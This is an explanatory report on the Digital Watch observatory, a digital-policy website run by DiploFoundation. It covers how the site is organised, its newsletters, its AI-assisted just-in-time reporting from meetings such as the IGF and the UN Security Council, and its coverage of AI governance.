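# The Digital Watch observatory (dig.watch): its organisation, AI governance tracking, newsletters and readers

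## What is the Digital Watch observatory, and how is its website organised?

The Digital Watch observatory is a free website that follows digital policy, meaning the laws, treaties, technical standards and negotiations through which governments, companies and international bodies try to govern the internet, data and newer technologies such as artificial intelligence. It has a news feed, background pages, a calendar and a document library. DiploFoundation (Diplo) produces the site for the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a Swiss-initiated platform for digital policy discussion. Diplo is a non-profit foundation that Malta and Switzerland set up in 2002, and it mainly trains diplomats.

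Diplo built the observatory because no single organisation handles digital policy. Governments negotiate e-commerce rules at the World Trade Organization, radio frequencies at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies) and the behaviour of states in cyberspace at the UN General Assembly, often in the same months. A large foreign ministry can send someone to each, but a small mission in Geneva may have one diplomat covering all of them alongside other portfolios. At the Internet Governance Forum (2015), the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy, Tereza Horejsova of Diplo recalled a new diplomat responsible for cybersecurity who had come to the GIP for help. She wanted one place to find the treaties she should study and the meetings she needed to attend.

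Thomas Schneider of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications told the same session that a big telecommunications conference in 2012 had ended in a clash between many industrialised countries and a large group of others, and that fear, rumour and half-knowledge had fed much of the argument. Geneva hosts many of the institutions that deal with the internet, but their specialists mostly talked to people in their own field. Schneider and his colleagues wanted Switzerland, as the host country, to offer facts that all of them could use.

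### Who runs it and who supports it

Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs and Federal Office of Communications started the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) in 2014, according to the platform's home page. Diplo operates it and supplies the experts, technology and administration. In 2015, Schneider said, the money came from the foreign ministry and the ministry responsible for communications.

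The GIP launched the observatory on 28 September 2015 with the Internet Society, an international non-profit that promotes an open internet and is the organisational home of the engineers who write many of its standards. According to the Internet Society (2015), Diplo would contribute 15 years of accumulated material, the GIP its international reach, and the Internet Society its local chapters, which could add knowledge of their own countries. The site opened with entries for 42 issues, 158 organisations, 335 policy instruments and 291 events. These entries had 1,638 cross-links among them, about two per entry, so linking was part of the design from the start.

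The Internet Society seems to have stopped being a partner at some point after 2017, when the Geneva Internet Platform still named it as one. A later About page on the Digital Watch observatory, which refers to events of 2018 in the past tense, lists only the Swiss authorities and Diplo. In mid-2025 the observatory's footer credited only the Swiss Confederation and the Republic and Canton of Geneva with supporting the work. Diplo and the Internet Society still cooperate on other things. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records that Diplo trained 30 participants from the Internet Society's fellowship and youth programmes in 2023.

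The project originally consisted of the website, a monthly newsletter and a monthly briefing. The newsletter is still published, and issue 109 covered April 2026. The briefing was a one-hour summary of the month's events, held in Geneva and online on the last Tuesday of each month. Groups in other countries set up "local hubs" to discuss it.

The public briefings have probably stopped. Diplo still mentioned monthly briefings in its report for 2023, but the ones it listed by month and subject were for the Tech Attachés Circle, an informal network of Geneva diplomats who cover digital issues. The observatory's menu still had a "Briefings" entry in mid-2025, but that is weak evidence that briefings were still being held. On the home page of about 1 June 2026, Diplo promoted its monthly and weekly newsletters but no briefings.

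### The seven baskets

Diplo sorts its policy topics into seven groups, which it calls baskets or clusters. The mid-2025 menu had 43 topics in this arrangement:

| Basket | Topics |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Digital standards; telecommunications infrastructure; net neutrality and zero-rating (exempting some services from data charges); domain names and other critical internet resources |
| Cybersecurity | Network security; encryption; cybercrime; child safety online; violent extremism; protection of critical infrastructure; cyberconflict and warfare |
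| Human rights | Freedom of expression; freedom of the press; privacy and data protection; the right to be forgotten; children's rights; gender rights online; rights of persons with disabilities; general principles of human rights |
| Legal and regulatory | Data governance; intellectual property; jurisdiction; settling disputes outside the courts; the liability of intermediaries; convergence, together with "over-the-top" services; digital legacies (a person's accounts and data after death) |
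| Economic | Cryptocurrencies; taxation; e-commerce and digital trade; consumer protection; the future of work; digital business models |
| Development | Digital access; capacity development; e-waste; inclusive finance; sustainable development |
| Sociocultural | Multilingualism; cultural diversity; online education; content policy; digital identities; interdisciplinary approaches |

The website lists digital technologies separately from its topics. An undated version of the Digital Watch observatory's home page, from 2022 or later to judge by its coverage of the war in Ukraine, listed ten, including artificial intelligence, blockchain, quantum computing, 3D printing and biotechnology. The separate list is sensible because a technology like AI raises questions in every basket. Adding the ten technologies to the 43 topics would also explain the "over 50 topics" that Diplo advertises, although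 Diplo's home page assigns all of those to the seven baskets.

Jovan Kurbalija, a former diplomat who directs Diplo, created the scheme. Diplo's About page dates the classification to 1997, but the scheme has changed since then. In his book *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, Kurbalija describes a "five-basket methodology" from that year, for a course that taught technology policy to government officials from Commonwealth countries. By the book's seventh edition, in 2016, the scheme had seven baskets, and Diplo had long since based its own courses on the same approach.

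Diplo also points to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development as a body that took up the classification. The commission's *Mapping of international Internet public policy issues* (2015) does use the same seven groups, under slightly different names. The commission's secretariat began with a spreadsheet of 24 broad issue areas from an earlier working group, reorganised it into 41 issues, and attached more than 680 "mechanisms" to them, meaning the organisations, negotiations, agreements and training programmes that deal with each issue. The secretariat did this work in collaboration with Kurbalija, according to a footnote, so the document is weak evidence that outsiders arrived at the scheme independently.

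The secretariat called the seven groups "only indicative" because many issues fit more than one, and gave privacy as an example. A human rights lawyer sees online data protection as a question of rights, while a trade negotiator sees it as a condition on moving data across borders. Engineers and security officials have their own concerns. Diplo placed the topic page under human rights.

Other choices have changed over the years or look arbitrary. Convergence, the merging of telephone, television and internet services, was an infrastructure topic in the 2015 mapping and is now a legal one. Labour law used to be listed as a legal issue, but its nearest equivalent today, the future of work, is listed as an economic one. Child safety online is under cybersecurity and children's rights are under human rights, so a reader interested in children online has to look in both places. Diplo has evidently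 considered reorganising the whole scheme. The variant home page with the ten technologies also had ten clusters instead of seven, with separate ones for health, humanitarian assistance and the environment. It looks like a trial, and the home page of June 2026 still has seven.

### The kinds of page

The present site dates from 2023. In the foreword to that year's annual report, Kurbalija called the redesign a relaunch of the "AI-supported" observatory. In November 2019, the home page consisted mainly of recent headlines and a list of issues to browse. The newer home page has separate entry points for technologies, policy clusters and processes, and the newsletters and longer articles appear above these. The longer articles are from the Analysis section, which Diplo added in April 2023.

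A subject's **topic page** is a good starting point for someone new to it. In 2015 Horejsova demonstrated the page on multilingualism. Recent news was at the top, with something new at least once a week. Below it were an explanation of the issue, which readers could print as a primer, and the relevant organisations and policy instruments. In 2023 Diplo added a section to every topic page explaining how AI relates to the subject.

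The observatory publishes news as **updates**, short items that editors tag by subject. Around the start of June 2026, the latest updates covered a German draft law on cyber defence and NATO's partnerships with Microsoft and two security companies. Readers can filter the feed by basket or by technology.

**Events** appear in a calendar of past and future meetings and public consultations, and Diplo attaches its reports from the conferences it covers. **Resources** are conventions, national strategies, laws, books and articles. Diplo counted more than 1,800 of these documents at the end of 2023.

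A **process page** follows one negotiation or policy process over time. The home page banner read "50+ issues, 500+ actors, 5+ processes" in both mid-2025 and June 2026, and the observatory's own copy from November 2025 used the same wording. The last figure is far too low, since the *Processes* list had 19 entries in 2026, from the Geneva AI summit planned for 2027 to the UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Some entries are really archives, such as those on the transfer of the internet's central address functions out of US government oversight, which finished in 2016, and the WSIS+10 review of 2015. Archives do no harm if readers can recognise them as archives, but the entry on the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act still described both laws as drafts under negotiation four years after the EU had adopted them.

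**Actor profiles** vary greatly in length. The *Geneva Internet Platform* profile consists of an acronym, a founding year, an address, a web link, two paragraphs and a map. The *International Telecommunication Union* profile starts with similar basic facts (founded in 1865, 194 member states, more than 1,000 companies and other organisations as members) and a summary of the agency's digital work, then covers policy issues one by one over many pages.

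The section on telecommunications infrastructure, for instance, lists the ITU's ten technical study groups by number and subject, and describes its part in the standards for 5G mobile networks and its rules for satellites. It also gives the growth in active satellites, from about 1,000 in 2014 to nearly 10,000 by 2024, which explains why those rules matter. A further heading covers AI. This is very useful for a diplomat who has to find out which committee deals with submarine cables, but less so as an assessment, because much of the text reads like the ITU's own account of itself, including the statement that it "is committed to connecting the world".

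The ITU profile is also part of the Geneva Digital Atlas, a directory of digital policy organisations in the city. The atlas uses the same seven baskets, according to the Digital Watch observatory's *Launch of the Geneva Digital Atlas* page. Diplo revised the pages of all 46 organisations then in the atlas in November and December 2023. Readers have less assurance that anyone has recently reviewed the other profiles among the 500 or more actors.

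### How the pages connect: the WSIS+20 review

The observatory's most thorough process page covers WSIS+20, the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). At the summit, which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, governments agreed on goals for spreading digital technology and called for the creation of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). They first reviewed progress in 2015.

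In spring 2025, the Digital Watch observatory's *WSIS+20 Process* page began with the procedure for the review. The ambassadors of Kenya and Lithuania had led consultations on how to run it, the General Assembly had set the rules on 25 March, and a high-level meeting on 16–17 December would conclude the review. The page then listed likely decisions, the most pressing of which concerned the IGF, whose mandate was about to expire. A timeline followed, then a history that took up most of the page. It covered the 1998 ITU resolution that first proposed a summit, the UN agencies in charge of each of the summit's 11 "action lines", and the two working groups that had failed to agree on how governments should cooperate over the internet. The editors had also rewritten the summit's documents, replacing "information society" with "digital society", to test how well they had aged.

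The page has a space for upcoming events relevant to the review. It also links to the process page on the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation of September 2024, because governments were arguing about how to avoid duplicating follow-up work. The ITU, which helps organise the yearly WSIS Forum, has its own actor profile. Editors tag items by subject, so each appears in the list for that subject as well as in its own section. The Digital Watch observatory shows the ITU profile under digital standards, a topic in the infrastructure basket, so a reader who came for the UN review can find material on technical standards without knowing which agency writes them.

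The system depends on people keeping every piece current. Diplo published a summary of each day's speeches at the December meeting, but the Digital Watch observatory's report for the second day, *UNGA High-level meeting on WSIS+20 review*, is under "Newsletters & Shorts", where a reader who looks only through the process pages might miss it. Governments adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025 and asked for another overall review in 2035, according to *UNGA adopts outcome of high-level meeting on WSIS+20*, a report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank. Diplo's list of processes described the review as concluded, but nearly six months after the vote, the home page box for readers who want to follow WSIS+20 still described it as a review that "will conclude" in December 2025.

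Diplo publishes the observatory's own material under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0), which lets anyone copy and share the text with credit for non-commercial purposes but not distribute altered versions. For example, a ministry can circulate a topic page to its embassies but would need Diplo's permission to publish a translation. Material from outside authors stays under their own terms.

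## How are its updates, newsletters and event reports produced?

Diplo's staff produce the observatory's content with a few outside writers and a growing amount of AI. They rely on AI most for conference reports, where it transcribes and summarises whole meetings. Diplo has explained that process in some detail, but its annual report has much less on how the team chooses and writes the daily news.

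### Daily updates

Diplo published more than 3,000 updates in 2024, according to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). That is about eight a day, or twelve per weekday.

Andrijana Gavrilović edits Digital Watch and heads Diplo's reporting from diplomatic meetings. The staff list includes several other editors and researchers but doesn't show how much of their time goes to the observatory. Diplo had 51 staff and associates that year for all its work, including 30 certificate courses, so the news team must be fairly small.

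Diplo also counted six "Digital Watch Knowledge Fellows" in 2024 but named only five: a political scientist in Thessaloniki, a law and technology candidate at Utrecht University, a lecturer in Madagascar and two content writers in Serbia. (The sixth may be Anastasiya Kazakova, whom Diplo lists among its staff as a "Cyber Diplomacy Knowledge Fellow".) A group this small can't follow every country first-hand, so most updates presumably start from official announcements and other outlets' reporting.

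In the foreword, Kurbalija attributes part of the site's improvement in 2024 to "AI-assisted curation", and Diplo also mentions AI translation tools. Diplo does not explain what the AI contributes to an ordinary update. If it drafts the text, it can get a date or a fine wrong, but it can do only limited harm if it just suggests stories to an editor.

The account of the observatory in Diplo's annual report also doesn't include criteria for selecting stories, sourcing rules or a corrections policy. Without selection criteria, a reader who finds nothing about a country can't tell whether nothing happened there or the observatory wasn't monitoring it.

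### The newsletters

Digital Watch says its weekly newsletter comes out on Fridays and had 48 editions in 2024. Edition 226 appeared in August 2025 and edition 239 in November, so the team seems to have kept to its schedule that autumn.

The monthly does not come out every month. In 2024 it had ten issues, numbered 86 to 95, with none for January or August. In 2025 the editors combined July and August, and Digital Watch's list of monthly issues has none for December. Issue 110 covered May 2026. If the editors kept to the 2025 pattern, the issue for November 2026 would be number 115.

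All ten issues in 2024 also appeared in French. Diplo curates the content "in partnership with" the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, which brings together French-speaking countries. It is unclear whether the organisation helps choose the stories or only supports the French edition.

Digital Watch's (2026) monthly for March 2026, Issue 108, is a good example of the format. It opens with a short summary of the main articles. It then has several dozen news items, mostly a paragraph each, under headings that roughly follow the observatory's baskets: technologies, security, economic, legal, development and sociocultural. The headings change from month to month. February's issue, for instance, had infrastructure and human rights sections but no legal section.

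The security section is by far the longest in the March issue. It covers topics from the Trump administration's cybersecurity strategy to Japan's new powers to hack back at attackers, and includes ten items on protecting children online. These items are more informative together than as separate updates. Indonesia was barring under-16s from high-risk platforms while British MPs voted down a similar ban by 307 to 173, and the argument for a ban in Ecuador was that gangs were recruiting children online.

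AI has its own section, with items grouped by theme and then by country. The themes in March were national strategies, sovereignty, content policy and security. Some entries are long enough to work as briefings. For example, the entry on the AI company Anthropic's lawsuits against the US government explains which statute the judge thought the Pentagon had misapplied, what procedural failures the court found and why a second case was under way in Washington.

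Four longer articles of very different kinds follow. The most valuable is probably the report on the first session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, wanted to appoint two leaders for each of the forum's working groups, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Russia, with support from Iran, China and a few others, insisted that all states approve the appointments by consensus. Russia also argued that an even split favoured developed countries, which are less than a fifth of the UN's members.

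The article attributes positions to delegations by name, in one case listing twenty in a single bracket, and notes that companies and civil society groups could still influence which topics the working groups took up. It would give a diplomat who missed the session most of what a colleague's cable would contain.

The articles on a failed World Trade Organization deal and on two US jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube combine reporting with analysis. The remaining article is an opinion piece that attacks the idea of companies selling intelligence "on a meter" and recommends "bottom-up AI", which communities and countries would build from their own knowledge. Only a note at the end identifies it as an adaptation of a blog post by Kurbalija. Readers should know that Diplo has an interest in this approach. It builds AI of this kind itself, and Kurbalija told an audience at the IGF (2024) that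 it would probably soon start a company in Geneva to offer its tools to the UN, the EU and governments.

The issue ends with entries on six events in Geneva, for which the editors seem to have reused text written beforehand. The entry on a broadcasters' seminar of 10–12 March begins in the past tense, then switches to the future with sessions that "will explore" various topics. Readers learn what the organisers planned but not much about what happened.

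There are other signs of haste. One item uses CSAM, the standard abbreviation for child sexual abuse material, to mean non-consensual sexual content in general. The March issue reports the launch of ProtectEU, an EU counterterrorism agenda, which the February issue had already reported (Digital Watch, 2026). None of this is serious for someone skimming the month's news, but a researcher counting policy events from the newsletters would have to remove duplicates first.

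In the May issue, Digital Watch (2026) told readers that it was trying out a new way to visualise AI developments. In the February issue, it labelled a feature on the next global AI summit "powered by DiploAI research". DiploAI is Diplo's set of in-house AI tools. The label is welcome, but "powered by" could mean anything from a literature search to a full draft.

### From a recording to a session report

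Diplo calls its conference coverage just-in-time reporting because the reports come out during a meeting or soon after it. People used to write all of the reports. In 2023 Diplo began combining human and AI work, and in 2024 it used this approach at events including the World Trade Organization's Public Forum, the European internet governance meeting EuroDIG and the IGF in Riyadh.

Gavrilović, Kurbalija and their colleague Sorina Teleanu demonstrated the system at the IGF that December. The process they described has these steps:

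1. Diplo records the session and keeps the video in its own archive.
2. Speech-recognition software produces a transcript in about 20 to 30 minutes. It often runs to 17 or 18 pages and sometimes to 30.
3. A person tells the system who is speaking and where each contribution starts and ends. Without this, Gavrilović said, a report would contain general ideas but not who had put them forward.
4. A language model condenses the transcript into a report of perhaps 1,000 words.
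5. The model analyses the arguments speaker by speaker. It lists where speakers agreed, partly agreed or disagreed, picks out thought-provoking comments and suggests questions for follow-up.
6. The system draws a knowledge graph, in which points stand for speakers and topics and lines show how they connect. Diplo makes one for each session, then combines them into a graph for the day and eventually for the whole conference.

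The team publishes the full transcript along with the report. A chatbot answers questions about the meeting, and subscribers get a summary every morning. Kurbalija said the AI supplies material for the summary from all the sessions, and Kurbalija, Gavrilović and Teleanu choose the points they find interesting. The team always marks which parts come from AI and which from people, according to Kurbalija.

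Gavrilović preferred Diplo's transcripts to the IGF's own captions because a human captioner can't type every word of a fast speaker. This session's captions support the point, as they turn the diplomatic term "silence procedure" into "science procedure" more than once. But a transcript can include every word and still get some wrong, and speech recognition tends to make mistakes with names and technical terms.

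The AI system can produce 50 reports a day, while a person writing them by hand could sensibly manage two. Gavrilović used to write them this way. A session took an hour and a half and the report another two hours, and three of them filled a day of at least nine hours. By the third report, the writer was losing coherence and could not always explain to the editors what a sentence meant.

By that measure it replaces about seventeen exhausted reporters, but the comparison leaves out some of the work. People still have to mark the speakers in every session, and Gavrilović did not estimate how long that takes. Gavrilović also did not mention an editor checking each finished report against the recording, which would take a sizeable team for 50 reports. When a person wrote the report, an editor could ask someone who had been in the room about a strange sentence.

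The lists of agreements also need care. Kurbalija pointed out that the speakers had not negotiated anything. The model compares their statements and lists what they have in common. Two ministers who both praise "inclusive" AI may therefore appear to agree, even if they would oppose each other over any actual text. Kurbalija recommended the lists mainly for finding people with similar interests.

### The Security Council pilot

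Diplo's best-documented use of the system is a pilot at the UN Security Council in October 2024, which Switzerland supported while it was an elected member. According to A Plus for Peace, a Swiss government website about the country's work on the Council, the Council met for about 600 hours in 2023. Anyone can watch the public meetings online, but the official records can take several weeks to appear and come as long PDFs. Small missions and civil society groups have little chance of searching all these recordings and records.

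The Swiss and Diplo chose ten UN Security Council meetings. All were "signature events", the debates that each month's Council president organises on a subject of its choice, and all touched on *A New Agenda for Peace*, a UN policy paper used as the framework for the reports. DiploAI had mostly handled technology and cyber diplomacy until then, so the team gave it the paper and official transcripts of roughly 20 Council meetings. Experts on the Council helped identify more than 400 topics in the paper and commented on the question-and-answer tool through about ten rounds of revision, according to Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting from the UN Security Council*.

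Because so much preparation went into ten meetings, the results may be better than those the same tools produce at a conference with dozens of sessions a day and no such preparation. The meetings also dated back to January 2023, and Diplo described its coverage of only two of them, on 21 and 24 October 2024, as just-in-time.

Diplo counted 185 speakers, 583 speeches and 396,172 words. It gave the total speaking time both as "201,221.25 min" and as 2 days, 7 hours, 53 minutes and 41 seconds. These can't both be right, because 201,221 minutes is about 140 days, more than five times as long as the Council met in the whole of 2023. If the first figure is read as seconds, it matches the second exactly. The speakers would then have averaged about 118 words a minute, a normal pace for a prepared speech, rather than the two words a minute implied by the figure in minutes.

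The unit is wrong but the measurement is probably fine, so this looks like a labelling mistake rather than something a language model invented. Still, nobody caught it on a page Diplo wrote to present its work on the Security Council, and a reader who copied the first number into a briefing would have been wrong by a factor of 60. Dividing one published figure by another takes a few seconds and will catch many errors like this.

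On the same page, Diplo reports 1,665 mentions of "development", compared with 360 of human rights and 27 of international humanitarian law. But 919 of those mentions of development came from a single meeting called "Peace and common development". Similarly, 329 of the 451 mentions of climate change came from a meeting about climate change and food insecurity. The totals depend heavily on which ten meetings the organisers picked, so they are poor evidence of what the Council cares about.

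### Invented content, silence and disclosure

The audience in Riyadh liked the tools but had questions about them. A participant named Anda, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, asked how Diplo dealt with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Kurbalija conceded that these models work with probabilities and will always invent something, and said that diplomats should have the final say.

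One remedy is to lower a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much it varies its choice of words. Kurbalija said that Diplo relied on this less and less because the answers became too cautious and lost quality. Diplo mainly uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead. When someone asks a question, the system searches Diplo's documents for relevant paragraphs and passes them to one of about twelve language models, which uses them to write an answer and cites the source.

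The search also draws on notes that Diplo's staff, lecturers and students have attached to texts over almost 25 years. Kurbalija put the number of notes at half a million. They explain, for example, what a term means in a particular negotiation, information that a general-purpose model might lack.

RAG helps, mostly because readers can check the linked source. The system can still retrieve the wrong paragraph, or the model can misinterpret the right one. Kurbalija's claim that hallucination is "almost impossible" with knowledge graphs seems too strong. A graph has a logical structure, but if software misinterprets a speaker's words when it draws the graph's connections, the error becomes part of that structure and may look more authoritative than it would in a sentence.

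Kurbalija said from personal experience that invented content was "very, very minimal", reported not having noticed any, and asked anyone who did to tell the team. Kurbalija did not give a measured error rate, and neither did Diplo or the Swiss government in their accounts of the Security Council pilot. The pilot would have been an ideal opportunity to measure one, since the UN eventually publishes official records of the same meetings. Diplo could compare a sample of its reports with those records and count the statements that the AI had invented, left out or given to the wrong speaker.

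Anda also asked about silence, which diplomats sometimes use to send a message but which a transcript does not record. Kurbalija admitted that Diplo was "faking it" by presuming that anyone who doesn't object is content. This works under a silence procedure, where states adopt a text unless someone objects before a deadline. Elsewhere he rightly called the presumption "tricky". A delegation may stay quiet because it has no instructions from its capital or is saving its objection for a smaller meeting.

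A professor from South Korea said that academics have to explain how they coded their data and set their parameters, and asked whether Diplo would do the same. Kurbalija said yes and promised to add a link with information about the models and methods, but warned that nobody can fully explain some parts of a neural network.

The tool is probably a combination of proprietary and open-source technology, as A Plus for Peace describes it. Kurbalija was less clear about this. When a Nigerian participant asked whether the model was open source, he replied that everything Diplo does is based on open source, and that privacy and intellectual property limited the sharing of data. But a few minutes earlier he had told Anda that the dozen models included ones from OpenAI and Google's Gemini, which are commercial services.

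## How does it follow AI governance?

Digital Watch covers AI governance on a topic page and several process pages, in its news and newsletters, and in reports from UN meetings. The news is mostly up to date, but the background text is less reliable, and the AI topic page contains both.

### The AI topic page

In May 2024, Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence* page began with a long overview for beginners. It explained machine learning through spam filters and a program that learns to recognise cars, then covered the policy questions under four headings: social and economic effects, safety and security, human rights, and ethics. It then listed eight laws and other initiatives, including China's rules on generative AI and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A section on technical standards named the bodies that write them and explained that diplomats should care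 about standards because companies can use them to show that they comply with a law. The overview also had a map of national AI strategies.

Below the overview are lists of the ten latest updates, ten events and ten documents, followed by 43 related topics and six actors.

The overview describes the EU's AI Act as "currently under negotiation", but the document list already includes the Act, dated January 2024. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023 and the European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including artificial intelligence authority governance provisions*. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the Act on 21 May, two weeks after the newest update on the page. At the time of that update, the overview was about five months out of date, and the January text in the list was not yet law. The Act entered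 into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024).

The lists stay current because new items appear on the page once they are tagged with the subject, but someone has to revise the overview by hand. Its opening paragraph places the arrival of ChatGPT "in the last few months", so it probably dates from the first half of 2023. The paragraph on China's rules can't be older than July 2023, and Diplo last updated the map in March 2024. The editors seem to add new paragraphs more often than they check the old ones. A reader who sees news from the previous day at the bottom of the page could easily assume that the text above it is just as recent.

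The lists also have problems. The ten updates go back only nine days, and they mix lawsuits by US newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft with an item on Malta's "digital diplomacy profile". The 43 related topics include every topic in the seven baskets, so the list doesn't show which of them matter most for AI. Only six actors are listed, although the overview names more than a dozen organisations working on AI.

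The overview wrongly dates the launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments that sponsors joint research on AI policy, to June 2022. Digital Watch's own profile, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2020, and the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) gives 15 June 2020. An OECD speaker at the IGF's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025) said that the partnership had merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024 and had 44 members.

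It is unclear whether Diplo has corrected these passages, but the newsletters cover more recent developments. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Weekly #264 Magninifica humanitas* (2026) reported on a Spanish draft law that would apply the AI Act and make an agency in A Coruña the main supervisor.

### Processes that bear on AI

In mid-2025 the Digital Watch Observatory had process pages on the Global Digital Compact, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It has since added one on the Geneva AI summit.

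The Compact matters for AI mainly because it led to two UN bodies. In June 2023, Digital Watch summarised UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposals for the Compact, which included an advisory body on AI. He set up that body the same year, and it recommended an international scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments wrote the panel into the Compact in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly established it, together with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others.

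Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reported that Guterres chose the Scientific Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. The UN's *Panel Members* page names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel presents an annual report to the Dialogue. The report is supposed to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can set out the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but can't tell governments what to do.

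The observatory's coverage is confusing about when the panel was created. In September 2025, Digital Watch's *Weekly #231 UNGA80 turns spotlight on digital issues and AI governance* (2025) correctly traced the panel to the Compact of 2024. But the February 2026 monthly reported that the General Assembly had "approved the creation" of the panel, which by then had formally existed for six months. The phrase probably refers to the appointment of the panel's members. The resolution itself is the safest place to check the date.

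The autonomous weapons talks began earlier and have moved slowly. In 2019 the UN group of experts agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of these weapons' operations, and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. Digital Watch reported both steps. In its review *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses, expected the group to hold its final session in September 2026.

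Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Digital Watch has already started covering it, with a "Road to Geneva 2027" feature in the February 2026 monthly that promised "ten key signposts". This should be useful to delegations preparing for the summit, but the Swiss government is paying for both the summit and much of the observatory, which makes it awkward for Diplo to criticise the summit.

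The coverage of the previous summit, in New Delhi, was not very critical either. Digital Watch spelled out all five principles in Prime Minister Narendra Modi's "MANAV" acronym. It also described two commitments announced at the opening, on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing AI in neglected languages, but didn't name the organisations that had made them or explain how anyone would check that they were kept.

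### The first Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Digital Watch had been covering it since September 2025, when its weekly newsletter reported on the launch event in New York. Before the Geneva meeting, its update *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported on a press briefing by Egriselda López, the Salvadoran diplomat who chairs the UN's cybersecurity forum.

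Digital Watch's event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, was the most practical item. It gave the mandate and the four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. According to the page, companies, academics and civil society groups could register until 25 June, but nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity.

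These details match UN sources. The UN (2026) gave the same dates and added the resolution number, 79/325, and the names of the co-chairs, López and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The event page included neither, although the updates supplied some of the missing information.

Diplo also seems to have reported on most of the meeting. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page on the site of a UN-led e-commerce partnership, looks like a later version of Digital Watch's event page, with the same text plus a list of 11 session reports. The last plenary is listed at 14:30–16:00 UTC, which matches the 16:30–18:00 Geneva time in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* programme. The list omits only the half-hour closing ceremony that followed. Below the reports, the description still included the phrase "will hold its inaugural meeting" and listed registration as open.

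The video is a better check on a session report than the UN's automatic transcripts, which also contain errors. In *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening, the speaker welcomes "over 50 1,600 written contributions".

Attendance figures vary. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a consortium that works on civil society's role in digital policy, gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. One figure may include people who registered but didn't come, or only watched online. The co-chairs' figure is better to cite because they ran the meeting.

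According to an automatic UN transcript, Diplo's executive director co-chaired the theme of gaps between countries. This role gives Diplo good access, but readers should know about it when they use Diplo's account of that discussion.

### Counting speeches at the General Assembly

Since 2017, Diplo has reported on the digital content of speeches by heads of state and ministers in the UN General Assembly's General Debate, held every September. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) reports that 94 speakers raised digital themes and 39 speeches mentioned AI. Digital development came up in 44 speeches, cybersecurity in 23, content policy in 7, human rights in 6 and economic questions in 4. Digital subjects made up 2.51% of all the language in the debate.

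Diplo credits its "experts and AI system" with the analysis but doesn't explain how they counted. The subject figures add up to 123, more than 94, so one speech can evidently count under several subjects. It is less clear what qualifies as a mention. A keyword search would count a speech that included "artificial intelligence" once in a list of global problems, but a human reader might not. The 2.51% is even harder to interpret because it depends on how Diplo marked the start and end of each digital passage.

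Diplo also described a "sharp rise" in AI coverage since 2022 and attributed it mainly to ChatGPT. That is very plausible, but Diplo gave no 2022 figure with the claim.

There is no comparable total for the next two years. Digital Watch's *UNGA79* (2024) offered a chatbot, knowledge graphs and "event statistics", but its overview had no count of speeches on AI. In 2025 Digital Watch published daily summaries that attribute each position to a country. The AI sections for the first three days cite 30 different speakers, so AI came up in at least 30 speeches in half the debate, compared with 39 in the whole 2023 debate. This suggests that interest grew, but the figures aren't properly comparable, because the summaries are selective and Diplo may have used a different method in 2023.

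The General Debate is a much better sample than the ten Security Council meetings in Diplo's 2024 pilot, since nearly every government speaks and each chooses its own subjects. A count can therefore show roughly how many governments thought AI worth mentioning in their most public speech of the year, but not what they want. In 2025 Costa Rica called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, Italy promoted a hub for African start-ups, Latvia wanted quick regulation without halting progress, and Bolivia feared that capitalism would misuse AI and "liquidate the planet". A count would record these four speeches identically. The daily summaries are therefore more useful than the 2023 figures, but they paraphrase, so anyone quoting a country's position should go back to the speech.

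### How the newsletters treat AI risk

Since at least 2023, Digital Watch has reported warnings that AI could cause human extinction, but its own commentary has consistently focused more on who controls the technology.

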